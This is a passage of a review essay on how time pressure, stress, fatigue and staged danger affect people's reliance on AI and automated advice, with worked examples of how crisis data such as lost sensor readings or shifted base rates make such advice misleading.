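In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules, which gave workers everything they needed to check the AI's recommendation. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70.

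The main experiment had 316 participants, who worked for 20 minutes either with or without timers. One timer counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per patient. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first.

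| Condition | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Seconds per patient, no timer | Seconds per patient, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79 | 55 |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants accepted. The timer raised it from 41% to 59% when participants saw the advice before answering, the clearest increase in any of these experiments. Over-reliance rose less when participants answered first, and they took longer.

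The average score nevertheless fell by only 0.03 when the advice came first, compared with 0.15 for participants without AI. The AI's recommendation was suboptimal for 40 in every 100 patients, so accepting 18% more of those recommendations affects about seven patients in every 100, some of whom received a second-best medicine that still worked.

At those average rates, a participant who saw the advice first would treat about 16 patients in 20 minutes without a timer and 29 with one. Multiplying these numbers by the scores gives roughly 12 points of correct treatment without the timer and 22 with it. The hurried, less careful participant might therefore do more good in a crowded emergency department where untreated patients deteriorate, but the slower one could do more good if a wrong medicine kills.

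A smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, had found no significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Once people had worked against the clock, they continued to work fast and rely on the AI in the same way after the timers were removed. Experiments that expose the same person to both conditions, as the pathology experiment did, may therefore understate the effect of time pressure. If this also happens outside the laboratory, habits formed under time pressure could persist after the pressure ends.

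The averages also obscure differences between participants. Those who over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, and under the timer they did no better than the AI alone. Those who over-relied less did better than both the AI alone and the unaided participants, even under the timer. Personality questionnaires predicted weakly, if at all, who would over-rely.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to look at a problem before answering from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the first stage depended on the task. Shortening the second tended to make people follow the AI less often, whereas in the alien task time pressure increased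 reliance among participants who saw the advice first.

The two results are compatible if reliance depends on which answer a person already has. People who see the advice first start with the machine's answer and need time to reject it, while those who have committed to their own answer need time to abandon it. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first responses. The luggage experiments are also consistent with this explanation. Rieger and Manzey shortened the time for inspection but not for reconsideration, and when the advice came after the inspection, the aid protected people from the effect of time pressure.

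### Deadlines, lost money and an explanation to read

A deadline is one way to make people feel that they must perform, and money is another. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the two. Their 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. They answered, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Each person judged eight reviews under each of these conditions:

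- 50 cents for every right answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for every wrong answer
- the bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds

The AI was a simple text classifier that was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not how accurate it was. One group saw only the verdict, another saw the words that had influenced the classifier, and the third read an explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers gave ChatGPT only the verdict to justify, and it could have written an explanation for the opposite verdict just as easily.

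Haduong and Smith measured how often people whose first answer was wrong accepted right advice, and how often people whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice. In the group given ChatGPT's explanations, the deadline significantly lowered both. Hurried people became worse at telling when to follow the AI, but did not rely on it more or less overall. Both measures also fell in the group shown highlighted words, though less clearly.

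ChatGPT's explanations probably account for much of this. They raised accuracy overall, perhaps because a strained argument for a wrong verdict made some readers doubt the verdict. Noticing a strained argument takes careful reading, and participants with a deadline read less carefully, spending about 20 seconds on a review, compared with 30 in the other conditions. They hurried because they were being timed, even though the deadline was 30 seconds and the average participant could have earned the bonus at the normal pace.

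The threat of losing money did not make people more careful, although Haduong and Smith had predicted that it would. Resistance to wrong advice fell by 6% among participants who saw only the verdict and by 8% among those who read ChatGPT's explanations. They spent no more time per review than before. Each condition contained only four wrong verdicts, and participants could resist one only if their first answer had been right, so each person's result in a condition would rest on about two reviews.

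### Does the quality of the advice explain the differences?

The experiments that report both a time limit and the quality of the advice line up as follows.

| Experiment | Short limit | Quality of advice | Change under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | 10 seconds, late answers allowed | Highly accurate on about half the images | More weight on advice, no more overturned right answers |
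| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 seconds | High or low reliability | No gain from hurry, less harm when advice came after inspection |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 5 seconds, then the next bag | Right 85% of the time | No greater dependence on the aid |
| Swaroop and colleagues, alien patients | 60 seconds, not enforced | Score of 0.70 | Clearly more over-reliance when advice came first |
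| Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | 30 seconds for a bonus | Right half of the time | Worse use of both right and wrong advice, where explanations came with it |

Time pressure did not increase reliance on the aid that was right 85% of the time, but it did increase reliance on the weaker advice about tumour cells and aliens. This does not fit the idea that people under pressure follow good advice more and poor advice less. Rieger and Manzey varied both reliability and time in the same luggage task, and whether time pressure harmed performance did not depend on which of the two aids people had.

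The gap in performance between the AI and unaided people fits the results better. In the alien task, the timer lowered unaided scores from 0.66 to 0.51 while the AI stayed at 0.70, so its advantage grew from 0.04 to 0.19. Relying on it more was reasonable, even though it meant accepting more errors. In the 85% luggage task, hurried people were only about a percentage point less accurate than the aid, so deferring to it brought little visible gain. This explanation remains a conjecture because the experiments differ in many other ways, but researchers could test it by making the task harder while holding the advice constant.

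Whether extra reliance helps depends largely on the quality of the advice. Relying more on a highly reliable aid would have helped the participants searching medical images, but it reduces accuracy when half of the advice is wrong.

Few researchers measured under-reliance, so it is harder to say whether time pressure reduces it. Swaroop and colleagues report how often people accepted flawed recommendations but not how often they rejected the best one. Rosbach and colleagues report how many of the 38 harmful reversals happened under time pressure, but don't give the same breakdown for the 29 helpful ones. Haduong and Smith counted both kinds of error and found that under-reliance and over-reliance got worse together.

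Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions in a simulated strike-planning task and tightened the timing towards the end. Under time pressure, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that busy people stop opening additional sources, at least when the source does some of the work for them. More frequent requests do not by themselves show that participants were more likely to accept the automation's output.

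### How far the results reach

The pathology experiment had only 28 participants with relevant expertise, all recruited through the researchers' own professional network. The larger experiments had hundreds of participants without relevant expertise. Expertise could matter because experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight than inexperienced ones, and an emergency physician might quickly reach a good first answer when an online worker has none.

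Most of the limits were also lenient. Pathologists and participants in the alien-doctor task lost nothing if they ran over time, and people judging hotel reviews lost 50 cents if they were slow. Stricter limits would not necessarily increase reliance. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more reliance because their limits were stricter, but the luggage task that Rieger and colleagues used had one of the strictest limits, with the bag disappearing after five seconds, and it showed no increase. A limit can also be too short for people to take in the advice.

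Nobody in these experiments could harm anyone by making a mistake. The pathologists were unpaid volunteers working from archived images without the patients' histories, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been less diligent than at work. If so, the experiment could overstate how readily pathologists accept wrong advice. It could also understate it, because some people would want to share the responsibility for a real diagnosis with a machine. The 80-cent penalty in the hotel task was the closest any of these experiments came to a personal consequence, and the people who faced it resisted wrong advice less.

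## Experiments with stress, lost sleep and staged danger

Researchers often call a countdown "stress", though nobody in the countdown experiments was frightened. Monroe and Vangsness (2022), in *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, had people find their way through mazes with a GPS-like guide and used time pressure as the stressor. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, distinguish stress from time pressure. A hurried person may follow a machine only because there is no time for anything else, so researchers have to induce fear or strain without a deadline to find out what it adds.

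Psychologists have long used ice water and the threat of electric shocks to study how stress affects memory and habit, but experiments that combine either with an AI adviser are hard to find. Haduong and Smith call stress an understudied factor in AI-assisted decisions. The common claim that stress makes people rely more on machines therefore rests largely on studies of time pressure, which often found only a small effect.

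### Stress without a deadline

McGuire and Bernkopf recruited 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. About half took the Trier Social Stress Test, which involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of judges who show no encouragement. The others did a harmless version. Afterwards, the stressed group had clearly higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol than the other group, and its scores on an anxiety questionnaire had risen by almost ten points.

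Everyone then played 100 rounds of a game in which they had to work out which of three numbers came next in a pattern. In each round they gave an answer, saw the answer of an "AI partner" and made a final choice. Two partners alternated every ten rounds. The experimenters told players both were right about 90% of the time, but one was right only 60% of the time. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the partner's answer.

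Stress made no significant difference to reliance overall. Each right answer earned 40 cents, but the experimenters told only half of the participants about the money. Among men who didn't know about it, those under stress followed the better partner less than the calm ones did, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Stress made no difference among men who did know. The paper's abstract says more broadly that stress affected reliance on the better partner. The 63 men were spread over four groups, so each comparison involved only about 30 people, and there were too few women (17) to test whether they reacted differently. The result is worth following up but is weak evidence on its own. It also goes against the common claim that stress makes people rely on machines more.

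Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how good their own answers were, which the rate of disagreement makes it possible to estimate. Let *h* be the chance that a participant's first answer is right and *a* the chance that the partner is right. If mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong numbers and the two make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$ah + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)(1 - h)$$

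Participants and their partners agreed in 44% of rounds. The partners' accuracy, *a*, averaged 0.75, which implies that the participants' accuracy, *h*, was about 0.5. Even the poor partner was more accurate than the average participant. When they disagreed, the good partner would be right about 86% of the time and the participant about 10%. With the poor partner, the figures would be 50% and 33%. In the remaining cases both would be wrong. The average participant would have done best by switching to the partner's answer every time they disagreed, with either partner.

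No group came close to that. People followed the 60% partner in 51% to 60% of disagreements, which McGuire and Bernkopf count as a good match, but someone who follows a better judge only 60% of the time misses correct answers. By this estimate the typical participant under-relied on both partners, and stress increased that under-reliance among the men who did not know about the money.

*The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, a 2019 plan for the experiment, shows that the experiment was also meant to test whether stressed people fail to notice when a machine is less reliable than promised. Such a failure would matter a great deal in a flood that spoils the software's data. Participants did notice, and they followed the poor partner much less than the good one. But they had already played 20 practice rounds with each partner before the stress test, so they may have learned the difference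 while calm. One result hints that stress can blur the difference. Among the stressed men, those who knew about the money followed the good partner 27 percentage points more often than the poor one, compared with only 10 points among those who did not know.

Motivated participants under stress also took longer to reject advice than to accept it, which McGuire and Bernkopf interpreted as a sign of more deliberate thought. But the final choices took little more than a second on average, which leaves little time for the kind of deliberation clinicians do.

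Stress may still change reliance, even though the experiment found no overall effect. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure raised pathologists' reliance by a little less than half the standard deviation between participants. An experiment with 40 people per group would detect a difference of that size only about half the time. McGuire and Bernkopf had wanted a larger sample, but pandemic closures prevented it. The timing is another limitation, because participants faced the judges before they used the AI, whereas a dispatcher gets the alert during a stressful call.

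### Trust moves and behaviour does not

Stressed participants in the naval experiment said they trusted both partners more than calm participants did. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, found the opposite. Their 36 participants, in three groups of 12, read a description of a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency and spent three minutes imagining themselves in it. They then planned a day in quarantine and stocked supplies for themselves and for a group, with advice from an AI agent called NAO. The severe group rated their trust in NAO at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7 in the mild group.

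The severe group did not take NAO's advice significantly less often than the mild group. When choosing supplies for a group, they switched to NAO's recommendation in 55% of disagreements, compared with 30% in the mild group. With 12 people in each experimental group, this 25-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be chance. However, six people in the severe group explained in interviews that they felt unsure what others would need and assumed an algorithm would know better. Nobody in the mild group said this. If the pattern is real, it would matter for crisis managers, who decide almost entirely on behalf of others.

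Yang and colleagues also measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning, at 19 points on the forehead. With advice from NAO, the severe group had four active points, down from nine when deciding alone, while the mild group had seven, up from three. They think this difference may reflect the severe group's lower trust. It could equally mean that stressed people checked the advice less closely without relying on it any more or less. Counting active points in groups of 12 is too crude to decide between these explanations.

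The experiment cannot distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance either, because none of the problems had a right answer. The researchers call their method of inducing stress inadequate because it relied on imagination alone. Yang and colleagues do cite two earlier studies, by Satterfield and colleagues and by Litaker and Mayhorn, as evidence that stress can reduce trust in intelligent systems and reliance on them.

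Stress also has mixed effects on trust between people. *To trust, or not to trust?* reports an experiment in which participants played an investment game after one of two acute stressors or a calm control task. Stress lowered trust on average, but differences in how strongly people reacted to it predicted increased trust. The experiment involved no machine, so it is only an analogy for reliance on software. If that reliance behaves the same way, an average effect close to zero could hide the fact that some people rely on software more under stress and others rely on it less.

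### Noise and workload

Noise is a mild stressor that researchers can switch on and off while people work. In one experiment, 60 people trained for four hours on a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system and then ran it for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. They could adjust how much of the work the automation did. They chose more automation in noise, which helped limit the harm to their performance.

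This is the clearest case here of people relying on a machine more under stress, since the study measured behaviour and compared it with behaviour in calm conditions. Relying on the machine more was also sensible in this case. But choosing to hand over a task is different from accepting a wrong recommendation, and the result gives no reason to think that noise would make people worse at catching errors.

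Heavy workload seems to lower trust in automation. In a simulated military task, 126 people had to choose the safest route for a convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser gave them conflicting information. They trusted the tool less when they had more work, and trusted the human more when they thought the situation was more dangerous. Most experiments on AI advice offer no human adviser, so they cannot show whether danger would make people turn from the machine to a colleague. Drnec and colleagues describe operators who, when busy, relied on poor systems they distrusted, so the loss of trust under workload may not have reduced reliance.

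### After a night without sleep

Experiments on fatigue are closer to real working conditions, and they do not support the idea that tired people simply follow the machine. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had people diagnose and repair faults in a simulated control task, once when rested and once at night after a long time awake. An automated aid protected their performance on the main task. When short of sleep, they used the aid more carefully and were less prone to automation bias. The trade-off was that they did worse on their secondary tasks and coped less well when the aid was taken away.

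That trade may be acceptable in a laboratory, where the secondary task is responding to a light, but less so in a dispatch centre, where it may be answering the next caller.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, studied 36 military personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor. Participants searched sonar images for objects of a given type, with an automatic aid that circled places where it detected one. They accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in each object they reported. They worked at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., half past midnight and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleeping in between. They did one of the two daytime sessions without the aid. The researchers used wristbands and cameras to check that participants stayed awake, and excluded another five people whose wakefulness they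 couldn't confirm.

| With the aid | Daytime | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right circles rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78% |
| Insight into own errors | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

By the last session, the operators' average sleepiness had risen from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale, and their alertness scores had fallen from above 80 to 58 (scores below 70 signal impairment). They still used the aid about as well as before. Although they trusted it less, they did not reject it more often.

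The evidence that fatigue made no difference is stronger for under-reliance than for over-reliance. Smith and colleagues used Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For right circles that operators rejected, "no change" predicted the data almost ten times better than a change did. For wrong circles that they accepted, the ratio was 1.01 to one, so the data fit both hypotheses about equally well. The observed rate of accepting wrong circles fell slightly, so nothing suggests that fatigue made these operators accept more of them.

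Practice may have hidden some of the harm. The night sessions always came last, after operators had searched two sets of images. Smith and colleagues think expertise and learning explain the steady performance better than the aid does. The aid had not helped in the daytime either, when operators found 79% of the targets with or without it. Nobody worked at night without the aid, but in an earlier study the same team found that trained operators kept up their performance without one.

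Whether the operators should have followed the aid more closely is unknown, because its accuracy is a military secret. In the daytime, they caught 73% of the wrong circles and overruled 22% of the right ones. By the formula for when checking beats following everything, their checking improved accuracy only if fewer than about 77% of the circles were right. The next morning, that limit was about 80%. This calculation counts all errors equally, which a navy would not do, since a missed mine can sink a ship and a false alarm usually wastes a trip.

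Fatigue did reduce operators' insight into their own accuracy. The score in the table is the chance that an operator was more confident about a randomly chosen true find than about a randomly chosen false alarm, with 0.5 meaning no insight. It fell because operators grew more confident in their false alarms, from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in true finds stayed at about 3.6. The change is modest, but commanders use these ratings to decide which vessels or divers to send. It could also weaken verification, because people tend to check what they feel unsure about, and nobody else can tell from the rating that a second look is needed.

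### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, went further than any other researchers in making people believe they were in danger. Volunteers followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide to a meeting room, where they were supposed to read an article and fill in a survey. The robot went straight there for half of them, but for the others it first went into the wrong room and circled. While the volunteers were reading, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could go that way or leave the way they had come in.

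All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. In a small follow-up with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Two people tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until an experimenter came for them, and two left by the main entrance.

All 26 people followed the robot, which is hard to dismiss as chance. However, only 13 had seen it fail. Although all 13 still followed it, the true share of people who would do so after seeing it fail could be as low as about 75%.

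A larger problem is that the experiment had no calm comparison group, since everyone faced the alarm. The volunteers might have followed the robot just as readily if it had been showing them out at the end of the session. A few minutes earlier, in calm conditions, they had followed it to the room even though it took a detour. The experiment shows that an emergency did not stop people from relying on a machine that had just failed, but it cannot show that the emergency caused their reliance.

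Robinette and colleagues had earlier run simulated evacuations on a computer, in which people mostly stopped trusting a robot once it had made a mistake. Those simulations can't stand in for the missing calm group or show that real smoke restores trust, because the two settings differed in more than fear. The robot in the corridor was physically present, and the volunteers had met it in a university building as part of an experiment run by people they had reason to trust. They might have assumed that nobody would leave a dangerous robot in charge of an evacuation. Because the study involved an "emergency guide robot", some may also have guessed that the alarm was part of it and followed the robot to cooperate with the researchers.

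Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, either. There was smoke in the corridor, and a robot labelled "emergency" might have had information about a safer way out. It had earlier made a mistake in finding a meeting room, which was a reason to doubt its navigation but little reason to doubt that the back exit existed. The dark room test is better evidence of over-reliance, because people could see that the advice was bad, but it involved only six people. There seems to be no direct replication with real smoke and a calm comparison group. One would be difficult to arrange, because participants must not know what to expect and may therefore be badly frightened.

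### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which the danger was imaginary and threatened other people. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to say which kind it was and then, after hearing a robot's opinion, decide whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians harmed by drone strikes. The experiments had 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online.

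The robot gave random opinions. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the laboratory experiment and 67% in the online one. Their first judgements had been right roughly 70% of the time. If people switch regardless of whether they were right, each switch lowers their chance of being right from about 70% to about 30%. A physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most humanlike virtual robot was only slightly more persuasive than the least humanlike.

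These rates are high, but it isn't clear that the prospect of killing affected them, because no group did the same task with harmless consequences. The number-pattern game offers a rough comparison. With only 40 cents at stake, people in that game switched to the 60% partner in about 51% to 60% of disagreements, which overlaps with the laboratory figure here. The two tasks differ in many ways, but both were hard enough to leave people unsure of their own answers, and that uncertainty alone may account for most of the switching.

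Participants also had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless, because they didn't learn whether they had hit enemies or civilians and couldn't check the images again. Their situation was closer to losing a gauge in the cockpit experiments than to ignoring one. Someone who doubts their own memory may reasonably give some weight to an adviser of unknown quality. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, switching would make sense only if the robot was right more often than the participant, and a person told nothing about its accuracy could easily have assumed that it was.

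The experiments show that grave consequences do not by themselves protect people against bad advice. Participants saw pictures of dead and injured civilians and were told to treat the task as real, yet most still gave way to the machine more often than not. This counts against the hope that people will scrutinise a machine more strictly when lives depend on it. It is weaker evidence about soldiers, who have training, rules of engagement and other people to consult, and who would have to live with the consequences.

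### Experience with AI

Some of the variation between these experiments may come from who took part. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario. Respondents gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their minds. The researchers also measured what respondents knew about AI and how much they had used it.

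People with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Task difficulty, respondents' self-confidence and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected whether respondents switched their answers.

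Horowitz and Kahn used a survey and did not induce stress, so their results concern a national security setting rather than an emergency. They also did not assign people to gain experience with AI. People who seek out that experience may differ in education, occupation or general attitude to technology, and any of these differences could explain part of the curve.

Their sample is still more than 100 times the size of the naval one, and their results suggest why small stress experiments disagree. If one group of 12 happens to include several people with a little AI experience and another includes several with none, the resulting difference in reliance could be mistaken for an effect of stress or could cancel out a real one. Researchers could guard against this by measuring experience before assigning people to groups. They could also give the aircraft task to a few hundred people after either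 the speech test or its harmless version, to see whether stress changes reliance in the same direction for novices and experienced users.

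## What crises do to the data behind the advice

In the experiments on deadlines and stress, hurried or frightened participants got advice of the same quality as calm participants did. In a real emergency, the advice can get worse just when people have the least time to check it. A flood that keeps a crisis manager up all night may also destroy river gauges, and the software will keep issuing forecasts from the remaining readings.

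### Readings and reports that never arrive

Sensors often fail where conditions are worst, so the missing readings tend to be the alarming ones. Suppose a region has ten river gauges, seven reading 2 metres and three reading 6, for an average of 3.2 metres. If the flood destroys the three gauges in the deepest water, the average drops to 2 metres, and software that uses the average will register a falling river.

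Data can also stop for reasons unrelated to the disaster. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, gives the example of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which issued food forecasts for more than 30 vulnerable countries until US budget cuts shut it down almost completely in early 2025.

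During a crisis, some places can't report what is happening there. In *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) compare two maps of Sierra Leone from the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, one of mobile phone coverage and one of officially reported cases. The reported cases appear in the areas that had a phone network. Paulus and colleagues take this as a clear sign that poor access and patchy coverage held back reporting.

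The match alone does not prove this. Phone companies build masts where many people live, and a disease that spreads by contact may also spread faster there, so the maps would look somewhat alike even if every case had been reported. Still, it isn't safe to assume that an empty area on such a case map had no Ebola.

When districts report different shares of their cases, software can rank their needs in the wrong order. Suppose district A has 100 cases and reports 80% of them, while district B has 200 and reports 20%. The software receives 80 cases from A and 40 from B, so it recommends opening a treatment centre in A, although B has twice as many patients. If the new centre then helps A report 95% of its cases, the next figures will be 95 and 40, which will seem to confirm the decision. Collecting more data in the same way won't reveal the mistake.

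Comparing several organisations' figures may not reveal bias in crisis data. In *Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making*, Paulus (2023) used 25 interviews and 47 documents to study the humanitarian response in Yemen. Politics, blocked access, topic choice and sampling methods skewed the data, and organisations spread the errors by relying on one another's figures. If two agencies report the same number, both may therefore have taken it from a single count.

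### Data that arrive but no longer fit

Even complete and accurate data can mislead if an emergency changes what they mean. People flee, avoid hospitals or crowd into them, and the official response changes their behaviour again. A model trained on data from ordinary months has learned relationships that may no longer hold.

The simplest case is a condition that becomes more common. Suppose developers trained a model when 10% of patients with a cough had a certain infection, and an epidemic has since raised that to 50%. If the infection still produces the same symptoms, the correct odds for a patient are

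$$\text{odds now} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\text{base odds now}}{\text{base odds in training}}$$

If the model puts a patient's risk of infection at 30%, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The base odds have risen from 1/9 to 1, so the correct odds are nine times higher, at 3.86, which is a 79% chance of infection. A doctor who sees "30%" on the screen might send this patient home, even though every symptom in the record is correct. Anyone who knows the new base rate can easily correct the estimate, but few people know it early in an epidemic, because finding it out requires widespread testing.

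Outdated records cause a similar problem. Forecasts of a disaster's impact combine information about the hazard with data on people and buildings, and SAPEA warns that they can fail when those data are out of date. Software that uses the last census to decide where to send rescue teams could send them to an evacuated district instead of the sports hall where its residents are now sleeping.

Finally, the event may be unlike anything in the training data. Crises are rare, so models have few examples to learn from, and those examples may come from very different places. A model trained on earthquake damage in a region of concrete apartment blocks may misjudge the damage in a town built of brick. Researchers call this mismatch "domain shift".

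### Why the advice still looks confident

A common type of prediction model adds up its inputs to get a score, *z*, and converts the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In an invented logistic model of flooding, the score is *z* = 2(*h* − 4), where *h* is the height of the river in metres. The model gives a 50% chance of a flood at 4 metres and 88% at 5 metres. If the gauge loses power and the system records the missing signal as a height of zero, the score falls to −8 and the chance of a flood falls to 0.03%, the lowest forecast possible.

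A more carefully designed system would detect that the reading was missing and might substitute the last one it received. If that was 2.5 metres, the forecast would be about 5%, which is less absurd and therefore harder to notice. Neither percentage shows that the reading failed, because the probability depends on how far the input is from the point where the model changes its answer, regardless of whether the input is accurate.

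The formula also explains why a strange event can make such a model more confident. An extreme input pushes the score further from zero and the probability closer to 0% or 100%, even if the model's training data included no similar case. According to SAPEA, current models can be overconfident, particularly when changes in the data have caused errors. Someone who uses the displayed confidence to decide which advice to check would skip some of the cases that most need checking.

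When bad data make a danger look smaller, the system usually gives no warning, which makes omission errors more likely. In *Roadmap Toward Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience and Management*, Lee, Comes and colleagues (2026) cite a tsunami in Indonesia that killed more than 1,200 people after an early-warning system failed to detect three waves. People had felt the earthquake but did not evacuate, which Lee and colleagues blame on the missing warning. It is hard to know how many people were waiting for one, because some may not have known that an earthquake can cause a tsunami or may have had no time to escape.

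### Analysts who noticed the fault and kept the data

People who notice that data are degraded may not repair them. In January 2020, Paulus and colleagues had 24 people in The Hague manage a fictional epidemic. Eleven were experienced analysts, who turn raw data into maps and tables for crisis organisations, and ten were experienced decision-makers from bodies such as the Red Cross and the US State Department. The other three were students, included because real teams often have to take in newcomers. The participants formed three groups, each responsible for one invented country.

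The researchers adapted data from the Ebola epidemic and planted two faults in it. In each country, they split the records of the district with the most infections so that each analyst had only one month of its cases. They also gave only one analyst per group the number of beds in existing clinics and left that column empty in the other files. The analysts could have fixed both faults by merging their files.

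In one country, the worst-hit district had 310 cases over four months, the most of any of the 14 districts. This is how it would have looked to an analyst who added up the cases in a single file:

| Month included for the district | Cases shown | Rank among 14 districts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 14th |
| Second | 20 | 14th |
| Third | 125 | 5th |
| Fourth | 160 | 5th |
| All four, after merging | 310 | 1st |

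An analyst could still have ranked the district first by comparing all 14 districts on the one month that the file covered in full. This would have worked for every month except the second, when the district had 20 cases and another had 21.

The analysts worked on their own for two and a half hours. All three groups found that their infection files differed, and one group told the others. Yet every group based its maps and tables on one member's file. In some cases a member uploaded a faulty file to a shared folder and the rest worked from it. No group noticed the problem with the bed numbers.

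The decision-makers then joined the analysts and had an hour to choose where to put a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres. They soon asked why parts of the map were empty and whether the data could be trusted. The analysts admitted they had been given different datasets, but those with the missing figures did not speak up, and the discussion moved on to where the centres should go. "Indecision kills," one decision-maker said. All three groups based their decisions on the faulty data.

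Paulus and colleagues mainly blame urgency. The analysts felt they had to deliver something presentable, and one said there was no point in going into data analysis with 20 minutes left. The researchers also suggest that people avoided conflict within their groups and were too eager to start using their favourite software.

Urgency is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group worked without a deadline. Lack of time probably isn't the whole explanation. One analyst proposed merging the files, and attempts to combine them began within the first half hour. Each group had only four or five small spreadsheets, so merging them should have been quick. It may have mattered more that nobody was responsible for the merge.

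In the last stage, participants could request any of ten new datasets after reading a one-line summary of each. Five summaries supported their choice of priority district and five contradicted it. The 17 people in the analysis requested an average of 2.9 supporting datasets and 1.8 contradicting ones, a statistically significant difference. They favored supporting data even though they knew their original data were flawed. Experience evidently did not remove confirmation bias. However, in later online experiments with 471 people, Paulus found that crisis experts were less prone to it and to three other biases than government workers, charity workers and the general public.

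Paulus and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which faulty data lead to a faulty decision, and people then look for information that supports it. This is an example of bias amplification, in which biased data, biased advice and human bias make one another worse. The experiment supports only parts of the cycle. The summaries revealed the main finding of each dataset, so participants had already seen the contrary evidence when they made their requests. They also never received the datasets, so nobody knows whether they would have moved the treatment centres. Lee and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand how human and algorithmic biases interact.

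The experiment tested analysts and the maps and tables they produced, with no AI adviser involved, so it applies to AI advice only by analogy. AI could make the problem better or worse. A current AI agent with access to all the files could merge them in moments. But if it had access only to the shared folder, it would receive one faulty file and no sign that the others existed. The decision-makers in the experiment had analysts in the room who knew about the discrepancy and admitted it when asked.

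### What happened to the COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, developers built many models from the data then available. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* reviewed 66 that had been published by 7 April 2020, 47 of them for diagnosis. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. It found 2,212 studies published between January and early October and kept 61 after screening them for quality. None of the models in those 61 was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

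Models that predicted which patients would die had similar problems. According to *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, every such model in a July 2020 update of the first review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. This means that weaknesses in the studies could have made the models look more accurate than they were, not that all their predictions were wrong.

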